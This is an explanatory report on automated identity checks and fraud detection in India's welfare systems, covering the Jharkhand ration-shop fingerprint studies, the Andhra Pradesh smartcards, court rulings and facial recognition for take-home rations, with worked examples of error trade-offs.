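# AI in state digital infrastructure and the interests of citizens

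## What these systems do and how their errors are counted

Digital public infrastructure refers to shared, state-backed digital systems, such as those for identity, payments and data exchange, on which many services run. The term has no agreed formal definition. Mudliar (2026), in *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency*, traces the idea to the experience of Estonia, India and Brazil. The term spread after 2023, when India chaired the G20 and the member countries endorsed it. Diane Coyle, David Eaves and Beatriz Vasconcellos argue in an International Monetary Fund paper that governments should treat such systems like roads or power grids, according to Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure, IMF says*. The comparison works for cost and reuse but less well for access, because a road is open to anyone, while a benefits system has to accept some people and reject others,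 and some of those decisions will be wrong.

### India's identity, payment and banking systems

Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number linked to a stored record of a person's fingerprints, irises and face. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs it, and enrolment began in 2010. Aadhaar has about 1.34 billion live holders, and more than 3,100 benefit schemes use the number, according to *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (India's Ministry of Electronics & IT, 2026). Authentication means checking that a person is who they claim to be. Aadhaar handles around 100 million authentications a day, and UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million, its chairman said in September 2026 (Business Standard, *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day*, 2026).

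The Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, has moved money instantly between bank accounts since 2016. In November 2026 it carried 24.72 billion transactions, about 824 million a day, the news agency IANS reported in *Festive cheer* (2026). They were worth Rs 31.13 trillion. Most UPI payments are small. In the first half of 2026 UPI made up 86.7% of India's payment transactions but only 9.6% of their value, with an average payment of Rs 1,297, according to central bank figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). People use UPI for everyday expenses such as groceries and bus fares, so a frozen account affects them the same day.

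The third part is a bank account for people who had none. The Jan Dhan scheme began in 2014 and now has more than 590 million accounts with no minimum balance, about 56% of them owned by women, according to IANS's *PMJDY accounts cross 59 crore mark, deposits reach Rs 3.17 lakh crore* (2026). The government links each account to the holder's Aadhaar and mobile phone and pays benefits directly into it, which is called Direct Benefit Transfer. India Tribune's *'Direct Benefit Transfer' transforms welfare delivery* reports the government's own figure of more than Rs 50 trillion sent this way. Most food support instead comes as subsidised grain, which the Public Distribution System sells to some 800 million people through ration shops, where the recipient has to authenticate in person.

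### Where a machine decides

Mudliar, who has spent a decade studying these shops in rural India, describes the monthly routine. The dealer types the household's ration card number into a machine and selects the family member who has come. That person scans a finger, and if the print matches, the machine releases the household's grain. If the scan fails repeatedly, the dealer can send a one-time password to the phone number on the Aadhaar record. A household that can't verify itself either way gets no grain that month.

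No two scans of a finger are identical, so matching software scores how closely the new print resembles the stored one and accepts the person if the score passes a threshold. Face authentication works the same way but uses machine learning. Face checks more than doubled in a year, from 120.4 million in November 2024 to 282.9 million in November 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025). UIDAI also uses AI to test whether the face or finger in front of the sensor belongs to a live person.

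Authentication is only one of the places where software makes the call:

- Record matching. Software compares names, birth dates and addresses across databases to decide whether two records describe the same person (the technical term is entity resolution).
- Eligibility. A program applies a rule, such as an income ceiling, to whatever the records contain. Often nothing here is machine learning at all.
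- Fraud flags. A flag is a system's mark that a person, record or payment is suspect. Fixed rules can produce one, and so can a trained model.
- Patrol allocation. Police software estimates where crime is likely, or who is likely to be involved, and commanders send officers accordingly.

The kind of software behind a refusal makes little difference to the person at the counter. A crude rule applied to ten million records can do as much damage as a neural network. But the kind of software affects how someone can find the mistake. An outsider who obtains a rule can read it, whereas a trained model needs testing on cases with known answers. Trained models may soon do more of this work. Biometric Update's *Will India's success with population-scale digital infrastructure translate to AI* reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi named welfare targeting and fraud detection among the things AI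 can improve.

### Two kinds of error

An exclusion error denies an eligible person a benefit or right. An inclusion error gives one to a person who is ineligible or does not exist. A false positive is a flag on someone who has done nothing wrong or is eligible. It becomes an exclusion error if the office cancels benefits because of it, but may do little harm if it only prompts a phone call.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and which one falls depends on the task. For fingerprint matching, a strict setting is a high threshold, which keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine holders. For fraud scores, a strict setting is a low threshold, because raising the threshold flags fewer people, so more ineligible people stay on the roll and fewer eligible people come under suspicion.

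Even a small error rate causes many failures at this scale. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of checks on genuine holders fail. At 100 million checks a day, that is about a million failures daily. If failures were random, someone who collects rations every month would have about an 11% chance of at least one failure a year. But they are not random, because checks fail repeatedly for the same people with worn fingerprints.

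Fraud detection has a further problem because fraud is rare. If 5% of a programme's 1,000,000 recipients were ineligible, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag 45,000 ineligible recipients and 47,500 eligible ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Eligible | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
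| Total | 92,500 | 907,500 | 1,000,000 |

More than half of the 92,500 people on the list are eligible, even though the detector hasn't malfunctioned. Eligible people outnumber ineligible people nineteen to one, so 5% of the eligible is more people than 90% of the ineligible. With the same detector, 18% of the people on the list would be eligible if 20% of recipients were ineligible, and 85% would be if 1% were. A vendor could truthfully advertise the original detector as correct for 94.75% of recipients, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be correct for 95%.

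### What a threshold says about costs

Whether to act on a flag depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a person is ineligible, *E* the cost of wrongly cutting off someone eligible, and *I* the cost of wrongly paying someone who isn't. Cancelling does damage only if the person was eligible, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. Continuing to pay has an expected cost of *pI*. Cancelling is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*E* is less than *pI*, which rearranges to:

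*p* > *E* / (*E* + *I*)

If wrongly cutting someone off is as bad as wrongly paying them, the office should cancel only when *p* is above 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the office should cancel only when *p* is above 0.9.

In the worked example, a flagged person has a 48.6% chance of being ineligible, which is below even the 50% threshold that would apply if both errors were equally bad. An office that cancels benefits for everyone on that list is therefore acting as if taking a benefit from an eligible person were slightly less bad than paying an ineligible one, though perhaps nobody there would openly defend that view.

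The formula needs accurate probabilities, meaning that nine in ten of the people who score 0.9 should be ineligible. It also uses one value of *E* for everyone, although losing a month's grain may irritate one household and leave another hungry. Averages can hide a group that bears most of the errors, which measures of fairness between groups are meant to detect. The formula considers only two options, but an office can usually take a third and continue the benefit while an official looks into the case. *E* is then only the trouble of answering some questions, so a much lower threshold is reasonable.

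### Whose interests

Citizens disagree about how these systems should be set, which makes it hard to call any one setting "aligned with citizens' interests". People eligible for a payment want it to continue until somebody proves a case against them. Taxpayers, many of whom also receive payments, want the money to reach the people it is meant for. Someone who has just lost their savings to a fraudster wants the bank to freeze the receiving account immediately, even on thin evidence, but the account's owner, who may have sold the fraudster a phone in good faith, wants the bank to get the evidence first. A person whom police software marks as a risk wants to know why and to have a chance to respond, while the neighbours may want more patrols.

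A good test of a system is whether someone affected by an error would have reason to accept it. That depends on whether an accountable person chose the trade-off openly and counted losses like hers, and whether she can get the decision reversed before the harm is done. People who disagree about the right threshold can still agree on whether a system passes this test. Adding up all the losses and choosing the lowest total is a worse test, because it requires agreement on *E* and *I*, which these people lack, and allows many small savings to outweigh a few families' hunger.

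The official frameworks are weak by that test. Mudliar points out that the G20's 2023 framework mentions human rights, inclusion and redress, but does not address how governments, when judging the efficiency of these systems, should count the money, time and dignity that citizens lose in using them.

### The case for automation

Some of the grain and money that governments allocate for benefits never reaches the intended recipients. Benefit rolls include "ghosts", which are dead, duplicate or invented people whose share somebody else collects. Officials with discretion over payments can ask for bribes or favour friends. Direct transfers remove some of the intermediaries, and biometric checks are supposed to stop people from collecting benefits in the name of ghosts. *Biometric payment systems and welfare benefits* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) counted 230 programmes in more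 than 80 countries that were deploying biometric payment systems. Even prominent critics of Aadhaar, such as Drèze et al. in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, accept that India's ration system has a long history of corruption.

The savings figures are much less convincing. DBT Bharat's *Estimated Benefits/ Gains from DBT and Other Governance Reforms*, a table on the government's direct-transfer portal, puts the gains up to March 2025 at Rs 5.14 trillion. It attributes Rs 3.13 trillion of that to food, from deleting 63.6 million "duplicate and fake/non-existent" ration cards. But the number of deletions does not show how many were correct. The office in the worked case could claim savings from removing 92,500 fake beneficiaries, even though more than half of that money would belong to eligible people. The cooking-gas entry also includes 11.6 million consumers from "Give-it-Up", a campaign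 that asked better-off households to surrender the subsidy voluntarily. RUPE's *Spurious Claims of Giant Fiscal Savings; Grim Realities* adds that the government has not disclosed its method for most of the entries.

A second official measure has the same flaw. The Ministry of Finance's *India's DBT* (2025) presents a "Welfare Efficiency Index" that rose from 0.32 in 2014 to 0.91 in 2023. The index gives savings a weight of 50%, the fall in subsidies as a share of the budget 30%, and growth in beneficiaries 20%. Cutting off an eligible person therefore improves the first two components and worsens only the last. The beneficiary count used for the last component reaches 1.76 billion, more than India's population, so it presumably counts people once for each scheme that pays them.

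### The case against

Critics object mainly on the grounds of rights. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 made subsidised grain a legal entitlement for about three quarters of the rural population and half of the urban. Compulsory authentication adds a condition that beneficiaries cannot control, because each month the network, server and scanner must all work and the fingerprint must be readable. FactChecker's *Jaitley claim on Aadhaar direct benefit transfer gain of Rs 90000 cr* recounts the economist Reetika Khera's 2017 argument that what the government calls savings is often the denial of legal entitlements. At a summit panel in 2026, a speaker described a similar case in which a Peruvian farmworker lost a food subsidy because an algorithm could not read her worn fingerprints, according to Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

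The government replies that the law already forbids this. Under the Aadhaar Act of 2016, no eligible person may lose a benefit because authentication failed, and officials must accept other identification. Mudliar's account of the ration shops is hard to reconcile with that. UIDAI's own records can't resolve the disagreement. The authority can count failures but can't tell which ones left a family without grain, because it keeps no information on the purpose of any check, as the Ministry of Electronics & IT told parliament. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reports that subsidised cooking-gas refills also require a biometric check from 1 October 2026.

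Critics also doubt that the technology targets the right kind of fraud. The economist Jean Drèze argued in Ideas for India's *Aadhaar bill and government benefits* that the main problem in the ration system had become quantity fraud rather than identity fraud. A fingerprint match can confirm who is collecting a ration, but it doesn't stop a dealer from handing over four kilos and recording five.

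Some harms are not counted as errors of either kind. Many families in rural Rajasthan send a child to the ration shop because children's fingerprints scan more reliably than those of adults who do manual work. The child misses school, but the system logs a successful authentication. Data that Mudliar obtained through a Right to Information request showed that children from households below the poverty line turned up disproportionately often.

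The critics' evidence has problems too. The Center for Global Development has observed that anecdotes shape the debate about exclusion because reliable, regular data are lacking, and that publishing such data would also help to establish the savings. Governments also have options besides relying entirely on machines or on paper. Drawing on more than a decade of research on biometric authentication in India's social programmes, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend safeguards against exclusion, including fallbacks that work offline, and would put recipients' experience ahead of fiscal savings.

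Three questions apply to any of these systems, in India or elsewhere. The first is whose values the system encodes, including who set the rule or threshold and whose losses they counted. The second is whether its errors came to light through an audit (a systematic test of the system's errors and effects) or only after people had gone hungry, fallen into debt or ended up in court. The third is whether oversight and redress worked, which includes whether an official on the spot had a manual override (the power to serve someone the system had rejected) and whether that person got the decision corrected and was compensated for the loss.

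## Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began requiring fingerprint checks at its ration shops in 2016. Three economists worked with the state government to randomise the order in which areas got the machines, so the evidence on how the checks affected the people who had to pass them is unusually good.

The ration system was improving before fingerprint checks began. Between 2001 and 2008, 80 to 85% of Jharkhand's subsidised grain never reached cardholders, according to Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, who have studied the system for years and criticise Aadhaar's role in it. By early 2017, in areas that did not yet have fingerprint checks, the share had fallen to about 20%, and at most 3% of ration cards were fake. They credit reforms such as computerised records, wider coverage and making people aware of what they were owed. None of these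 required accepting more exclusion to reduce corruption.

Dealers stole the remaining fifth in two main ways. Some took a cut from each household's monthly ration, a practice called *katauti*. Others gave a household nothing, sold its entire ration and altered the ledger to hide the theft. Fingerprint checks can't stop *katauti*, but they might prevent the second kind of theft if the state used the records to check on dealers.

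### How the two reforms worked

The technology was simple. The machines compared fingerprints by similarity score, and everything after that was subtraction.

In the first reform, the state put an electronic sales machine in each shop. Every household had to get an Aadhaar number, link it to its ration card (officials call this "seeding") and have a member scan a finger at each purchase. The government kept sending each dealer enough grain for every household on the shop's list, whatever the machine had recorded the month before.

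The second reform, called reconciliation, began in July 2017. The state took the grain it had sent to a shop, subtracted the sales recorded on the shop's machine, assumed the rest was still in the storeroom and cut the next shipment by that amount. Suppose a dealer receives 20 kg for a household that gets nothing that month. Before the reform, another 20 kg would arrive the next month, so the dealer could sell the first lot. With reconciliation, the dealer gets no second lot and has to keep the first to serve the household.

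The state counted back to the day each machine was installed, which in some areas was 11 months before July. According to the records, the average dealer in those areas had more than 7,700 kg of undistributed grain by the end of June, or about a month's supply for a typical shop with 300 cards. This backlog had grown by roughly 700 kg a month, less than a tenth of what such a shop distributes monthly. The state deducted all of it, although many dealers had already disposed of some or all of the grain.

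### Fingerprint checks on their own

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied 132 sub-districts in ten districts. A random draw put 87 of them in the group that got machines first, and the other 45 got theirs in May 2017. The researchers followed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries, from a sample representing 15.1 million people, and compared what households received with what the government had sent. Neither figure is enough alone. Government records show what the state spent and household surveys show what people got, while leakage, the grain that goes missing, is the difference:

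leakage = grain sent to shops − grain received by households

Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce average leakage. The state was still sending the full amount, so leakage could fall only if households received more, and they didn't. The cost of collecting rations rose by 17%, mostly because people made more wasted trips to the shop.

The share of people who got nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, which across 15.1 million people would mean about 360,000 losing their grain. The estimate is on the edge of statistical significance, so the experiment is better evidence that some people were excluded than of how many. The harm was concentrated among households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar when the checks began, which is why the average over all cardholders looks mild.

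Drèze and Khera, with two co-authors, had reached much the same view in 2017 from a survey of 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages. They called the result "pain without gain" and said that widows, elderly people and manual workers had suffered most. Khera told The Wire that most households reported receiving the same amounts before and after the machines arrived, which suggests that dealers were still keeping some of the rations. An earlier analysis of government data by Drèze, reported by Scroll.in, found that cardholders in Ranchi district received only 49% of their entitlement after the checks became compulsory there. That figure has no comparison group, and the experiment found no average loss close to that size.

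Few cardholders could use the official fallback, a one-time password, because most lacked a phone number that was consistently available and correctly linked to their Aadhaar record (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022, *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*).

Dealers could also override the fingerprint check unofficially, out of goodwill. Drèze and colleagues describe a widow living alone whose fingerprints the machine could not read. While the state kept sending full shipments, her dealer could still give her rice at no cost to himself. After reconciliation began, any rice he gave her without a scan stayed on his record as unsold stock, and the state deducted it from his next shipment.

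### What happened when shipments fell

Reconciliation started everywhere at once, so there was no random comparison group. The economists compared the months from July 2017 onward with the earlier trend. They also checked sugar, salt and kerosene, which the same shops sold but which the state did not reconcile.

Grain shipments fell sharply in the first month, and fell most where the machines had been running longest. The first two rows of the table are Muralidharan and colleagues' estimates, and the last two are calculated from those by multiplication.

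| First month of reconciliation | Machines for 11 months | Machines for 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value of grain sent to shops | 37% | 19% |
| Share of that fall borne by beneficiaries | 34% | 22% |
| Beneficiaries' loss per Rs 100 normally sent | Rs 13 | Rs 4 |
| Fall in leakage per Rs 100 normally sent | Rs 24 | Rs 15 |

Some dealers told cardholders that no grain had come. In Latehar district, Drèze and a co-author visited villages where everyone had gone without a month's ration and nobody could understand why. The economists estimated in 2020 that an extra 1.6 million people got nothing in July in the areas with 11 months of records, or 13% of beneficiaries there. Their published paper estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries, or 10 to 13% of the people the sample represented, lost access at some point during the reforms. For many of them this may have meant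 one missed month, and for others a permanent loss.

Dealers and cardholders complained. The government granted repeated exemptions and suspended reconciliation after four months. It resumed the policy in August 2018, after the study had ended.

### The dispute over the results

The two teams agree about fingerprint checks without reconciliation, but disagree about reconciliation itself and about how the first team described it to the public.

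When the working paper came out in February 2020, Muralidharan tweeted that requiring Aadhaar had led to "considerable reduction in leakage", and included a title page that referred to experimental evidence. Drèze and colleagues objected that the experiment had found no such reduction. The fall in leakage came from the before-and-after comparison, and the tweet didn't mention that the policy behind it had collapsed within four months. They also pointed out that the economists' original analysis plan did not mention reconciliation, which first appeared in a second plan, dated April 2018, after the data had been collected.

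In their reply, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have separated the randomised results from the rest, but denied any intent to mislead. They said they were equally confident in both. Leakage fell abruptly in the month reconciliation began, and only for the goods that the state reconciled. The fall was also larger in areas randomly chosen to receive machines early. Dealers will pay a smaller bribe for a ration-shop licence if they expect to steal less, and even before reconciliation started, dealers in those areas expected the future bribe to be about Rs 23,000, compared with Rs 81,000 elsewhere, a difference of 72%.

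This is good evidence that reconciliation caused the drop, but weaker evidence that dealers became more honest. Leakage here means grain sent minus grain received in the same month, so if a dealer hands out rice kept back in the spring, July's leakage falls even though the dealer has given up nothing new. Drèze and colleagues call the episode a temporary recovery of past leakages. By their reading of the economists' estimates, leakage in the fourth month was above its earlier trend, while households were still receiving less than before. The bribe figures record what dealers expected before the policy began, so they cannot show what dealers did after it collapsed.

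The teams also quote different figures for the share of the cut in shipments that beneficiaries bore. In the early areas, it was 34% in July, the first month, and 49% over all four months. Muralidharan and colleagues prefer the July figure as a guide to the long run because the state was still following its own rules then. It later relaxed them so far that many dealers had negative stocks on record. But the backdated deduction also hit hardest in July, and Muralidharan and colleagues blame it for most of the harm, so it is hard to treat that month as both a one-off shock and the best forecast of normal operation.

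The economists' case for reconciliation therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened with a "clean slate", if every dealer had started with a recorded stock of zero. Areas had been chosen at random to get machines early, so chance also determined which dealers had large recorded stocks in July. The economists made their estimate by comparing areas with large and small stocks. They found that leakage would still have fallen significantly, though by less, and that beneficiaries would not have suffered significant harm.

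The method works only if getting machines early affected later outcomes only through the recorded stock. Drèze and colleagues called the method speculative and the data noisy, and the economists answered that nobody had suggested another route. Practice with the machines is at least one possible route. Dealers and households in the early areas had nine more months of it, and dealers may have used some of that time to learn how to get round the machines. The clean-slate result is a reason to try the gentler version with close monitoring, but it is not enough to assume that version would be safe.

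Some dealers got round the system by taking a fingerprint and handing over no grain. Others told cardholders that a scan had failed when it had worked. Such tricks corrupt the sales records that reconciliation depends on. The economists also considered the more general problem that a dealer could tell a household to sign for grain it hasn't received or get none next month. The household has some power too, since the dealer needs its fingerprint, and the economists don't claim to know which effect would be stronger over time.

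In their last contribution, in November 2020, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi said that the lack of a randomised test had never been their main concern. They wanted convincing evidence of any kind that leakage had fallen and stayed down. They added that a government adviser might reasonably recommend more uses of Aadhaar, provided officials paid more attention to beneficiaries. Someone advising the beneficiaries, however, might warn them against it, because the Jharkhand government was unlikely to pay that attention. On the evidence from 2017, the second adviser has the better case. Nobody disputes the harm, and although the economists' results show that reconciliation can cut leakage, nobody has shown that it did so for long in Jharkhand.

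### Ration cards the state deleted

In March 2017, in a third measure alongside the other two, Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that every ration card without an Aadhaar link would become void on 5 April. Under this rule, a missing link counted as proof that the household didn't exist. The rule was much cruder than the record-matching software that later cancelled cards in Telangana.

The state said it had removed fake ration cards. The economists checked by looking for the households. The Wire reported that the state had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in their sample. Of those 213, 26 were fake and 187, or 88%, belonged to real households.

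That percentage is a share of cancelled cards, not of all cards. Real households whose cards the state cancelled made up about 5% of the sample. The 88% is based on only 213 cases, so sampling error alone puts the true figure anywhere from about 83 to 92%. The Wire also wrote that these households "qualified" for rations, but a real household can be ineligible. Drèze and colleagues think few were, because most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible and the cancellation drive had little to do with eligibility. Some cancellations were also routine. Drèze told The Caravan that when a joint family splits, officials often cancel the old card and issue new ones. So the share of wrongful cancellations is at most 88%, and probably somewhat lower.

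If 12% of cancelled cards were fake, that is still a very poor record for a measure aimed at fakes. At that rate, cancelling makes sense only if cutting off a real household is less than about one seventh as bad as giving rations to a non-existent one (from *p* > *E* / (*E* + *I*), with *p* at 0.12). The 12% figure also undermines the state's own numbers. In March 2017 the chief secretary spoke of nearly 300,000 invalid cards. In September the government claimed more than 1.1 million fakes, a figure it later retracted. If the sample represents the whole state, about 37,000 of the original 300,000 were fake. The national savings estimate is based on the same kind of count.

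Cards without an Aadhaar link tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste households. The state did not tell these households that it had cancelled their cards, or why, so they could find out only when the ration shop refused them food. As of September 2020, the state had not published the list of cancelled cards, despite repeated appeals.

Santoshi Kumari, the 11-year-old daughter of one such family in Simdega district, died on 28 September 2017 after asking for rice that the household did not have. The government blamed malaria, while activists and neighbours blamed hunger. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Officials did not have to look at the family's circumstances before stopping its rations.

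### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had earlier studied a biometric system that worked much better. Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, gave people smartcards linked to their fingerprints and to new bank accounts. Recipients used the cards to collect wages from a public jobs programme and pensions for elderly, widowed and disabled people. The state introduced the system in sub-districts in random order over two years, across eight districts with 19 million people.

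According to J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, leakage fell by 41% in the jobs programme and 47% in pensions. Government spending did not change, so the gain went to recipients. Weekly earnings from the jobs programme rose by 24%, or Rs 35. Workers received their payments six to ten days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting them. Nobody appears to have lost access. Household participation in the jobs programme rose by seven percentage points from 42%, and about nine in ten recipients said they preferred the new system.

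Andhra Pradesh used similar technology to Jharkhand's but under different rules. It never made the card compulsory, and after two years about half of payments still went through the old system. When people's fingerprints would not scan, staff could take a print on paper or ask a trusted local official to vouch for them. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the contrast to political priorities, with Andhra Pradesh aiming to improve recipients' experience and Jharkhand aiming to save money.

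Drèze and colleagues lean more towards a technical explanation, and argue that smartcards suit ration shops better than Aadhaar because they don't need a live connection to a central database. The Jharkhand data give that argument little support. Fingerprint checks did no more harm where the mobile signal was poor, or where machines had to work online, than elsewhere. But comparing Jharkhand with Andhra Pradesh can't settle whether the technical explanation is right, because the programmes differed in other ways. Jharkhand was distributing grain, while Andhra Pradesh was distributing cash, and also moved payments into villages and paid banks a 2% commission on what they delivered. Payments became faster for people with and without smartcards, so J-PAL attributes the faster payments to the new delivery arrangements. It attributes the fall in leakage to the biometrics.

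If officials can record a payment without a fingerprint, a corrupt official can record one that never took place. In the trial, leakage did not fall for people without smartcards, so theft from them presumably continued much as before, but they were still paid. The state accepted some continuing theft in order not to cut anyone off, and total leakage still fell by more than 40%.

India's Finance Ministry cited the trial in two annual Economic Surveys to argue for biometric authentication in every anti-poverty scheme, and in 2016 parliament passed the Aadhaar Act. But the trial had tested a voluntary system with generous overrides, while the one in Jharkhand was compulsory and had almost none.

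The trial had a better effect in Andhra Pradesh. In 2013 the state nearly dropped smartcards after overwhelmingly negative reports from local officials, but it kept them after senior officials saw what recipients said. Jharkhand's senior officials had no comparable way to hear from recipients. Muralidharan and colleagues now recommend that governments regularly phone recipients to ask whether they got their food. Such calls would have revealed the July 2017 failure within weeks.

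### The Supreme Court's 2018 judgment

Jharkhand had cancelled the ration cards and had suspended and restarted reconciliation by the time India's Supreme Court ruled on Aadhaar in September 2018. The majority held that the state could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits, except for children. It also barred private companies from demanding the number for services such as bank accounts.

The legal test was proportionality, meaning whether a measure's benefits justify its intrusion on people's rights. Evidence of exclusion should matter a great deal under that test. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025), by the lawyer John Simte, reports that the majority judges dismissed accounts of systematic exclusion as anecdotal or unverified, and treated studies of authentication failures as "disputed questions of fact" that they would not resolve. They accepted the government's assurance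 that nobody would lose benefits for lack of Aadhaar, and on that basis found the intrusion small and proportionate.

The judges could not run a household survey, and the largest study of the question did not appear until February 2020, so some caution was reasonable. But the government's assurance was also a factual claim, and they did not hold it to the same standard. Because they treated the harm as unproven and the safeguard as working, they had little to weigh against the scheme. As Muralidharan and colleagues point out, the majority did recognise that compulsory Aadhaar carried a real risk of exclusion and that fallbacks would be important, but in Jharkhand's ration shops the fallback was the password that few cardholders could use.

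Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented, arguing that denying someone an essential service because authentication failed would breach the constitution, and that courts should judge such systems by their actual effects, especially on the most vulnerable. His approach would have made the evidence from the ration shops central to the case. In February 2019, the government again made it compulsory in Jharkhand to link ration cards to Aadhaar, which The Wire says the majority's ruling made possible.

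The court came closer to Chandrachud's view in April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*. The petitioners included people with facial injuries and visual impairments who could not pass remote identity checks that required actions such as blinking at a camera. The judges treated the failure as a fault in the system's design. They issued 20 directions, which include keeping paper and offline alternatives and accepting thumbprints. But those directions concern the checks that banks, brokers and phone companies run on their customers, and ration shops still operate under the 2018 ruling.

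## Facial recognition for mothers' and children's food

India's food programme for mothers and young children now uses facial recognition, and it has run into many of the same problems as the fingerprint scanners in Jharkhand's ration shops. The programme, Integrated Child Development Services, is 50 years old and works through about 1.4 million local centres called Anganwadis. Each is run by a woman from the neighbourhood, who teaches the young children, weighs them and gives out food for a modest honorarium. Children aged three to six eat a cooked meal at the centre, while pregnant women, nursing mothers and younger children get packets of food known as take-home rations. Since 1 July 2025, collecting these packets has required a face match.

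### How the check works

Workers keep their records in a phone app called the Poshan Tracker, which the Ministry of Women and Child Development launched in 2021. The ministry's own description, in 5 Dariya News' *Annapurna Devi chairs meeting of the Parliamentary Consultative Committee* (2025), has two stages:

- Registration, which happens once. A one-time password goes to the phone number on the woman's Aadhaar record. The worker enters it and photographs the woman, and the software checks her against her Aadhaar details.
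- Collection, which happens every month. The worker takes a new photograph, and the app compares it with the one from registration.

For children up to six, the software checks a parent's or guardian's face, because the Aadhaar issued to children under five contains no biometrics, according to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*. A child can therefore lose food if her mother's face has changed.

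Registration and collection fail for different reasons. At registration, the Aadhaar photograph may be many years old, or the phone that receives the password may be with a husband working in another city. At collection, the reference photograph is more recent, but it may show a woman late in pregnancy, and she may look different after the birth. Accepting another identity document would help with registration, but collection would still need a way to hand over food after a failed match.

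The ministry piloted the check in August 2024 in five states and the city of Chandigarh, and extended it across India that December without making it compulsory. In March 2025 a member of parliament from Tamil Nadu asked for a review (Rajya Sabha, *Need to review the facial recognition system for issuing Take Home Ration*, 2025). The ministry went ahead with an order on 30 May. Counterview (2025) reported that officials told workers on 30 June to reinstall the app, and that the new version lacked the manual override that had let them bypass the face check.

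### Detecting a face and matching one

Face detection locates any faces in a picture, but on its own it can't tell one woman from another. Face matching estimates whether two pictures show the same person. A matcher typically uses a trained neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, and then scores how similar the two lists are.

In *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) reported for Decode, part of the Indian news site BOOM, that the recognition system "runs on" Google's ML Kit, a free set of tools for app developers. A researcher at Aalto University in Finland had found references to ML Kit's face detection library in the app's installation file. Google replied that ML Kit has no facial recognition capabilities and runs on the phone, and that Google can't see which apps use it. The company put responsibility on the developers.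 The updated version, Pulitzer Center's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* (2026), says instead that the app pairs ML Kit with "an undisclosed matching system".

ML Kit could still cause some failures, for example by not finding a face in a dim room, but it can't decide whether a woman is the person in her photograph. The Aalto researcher is right that ML Kit isn't designed to recognise people over time, but that doesn't tell us how good the software that does the matching is.

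The government has not disclosed who made that matcher, what threshold it uses, how often it rejects genuine women or whether anyone tested it on pregnant women. The ministry did not answer Decode's formal information request about outside audits. The ministry owns the app, the state's National e-Governance Division implements it, and a private firm, Daffodil Software, helped to build the platform, according to Decode's second report, Pulitzer Center's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026). Because the monthly check works offline, its matcher presumably runs on the phone and may not be the same software that checks the Aadhaar record at registration.

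A basic test would not be hard. The ministry could photograph a few thousand women at intervals during and after pregnancy and count how often the app rejected them.

### What the official figures count

Madhukalya reported in *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* that 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through the face check by December 2025. The ministry gave the share as 52.68%, but its own counts give 59%. Rizwan wrote that nearly half of those eligible "had been locked out".

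The figure doesn't support that. Of the 19.4 million people the system had not served, about 17 million had completed their paperwork. The app rejected some of them, but others may not have come, or may have received food from a worker who skipped the scan. Some centres had no food to give. The figure can also omit refusals, since a woman the app rejected for four months and accepted in the fifth would count as served.

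By June 2026 the ministry was reporting a much better figure, with 97.87% of 43.7 million eligible people verified and 932,322 unmatched, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). This appears to count people who have passed the one-time registration. A woman who registered in March and failed the monthly match in June would still count as verified. A worker may have fed an unmatched woman anyway. Anyone whose name a worker had deleted would be in neither group.

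Two opposition members of parliament, Mansoor Ali Khan and Priyanka Gandhi Vadra, asked the ministry how many people had been denied food or received it late because of the checks. The minister replied with the verification rate. Khan asked, "where is the outcome data?" and promised to raise the issue again in the next session.

Deleting people who fail facial recognition from the roll raises the verified share. Suppose a centre has 100 women on its roll, and only the 90 who pass get food. Deleting the other 10 raises the verified share from 90% to 100%, but the same 90 women get food.

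| What the centre does | Women on roll | Verified | Verified share | Original women without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| Deletes 8 who failed | 92 | 90 | 97.8% | 10 |
| Deletes 8 and enrols 8 others who pass | 100 | 98 | 98% | 10 |
| Gets 8 who failed through the check | 100 | 98 | 98% | 2 |

The last two rows would look identical on a dashboard. Enrolling eight new women feeds eight more people but doesn't help the ten who failed. Correcting eight Aadhaar records may take weeks of travel and waiting, while deleting eight names takes minutes, so a supervisor who is held responsible for the percentage has a reason to prefer deletion.

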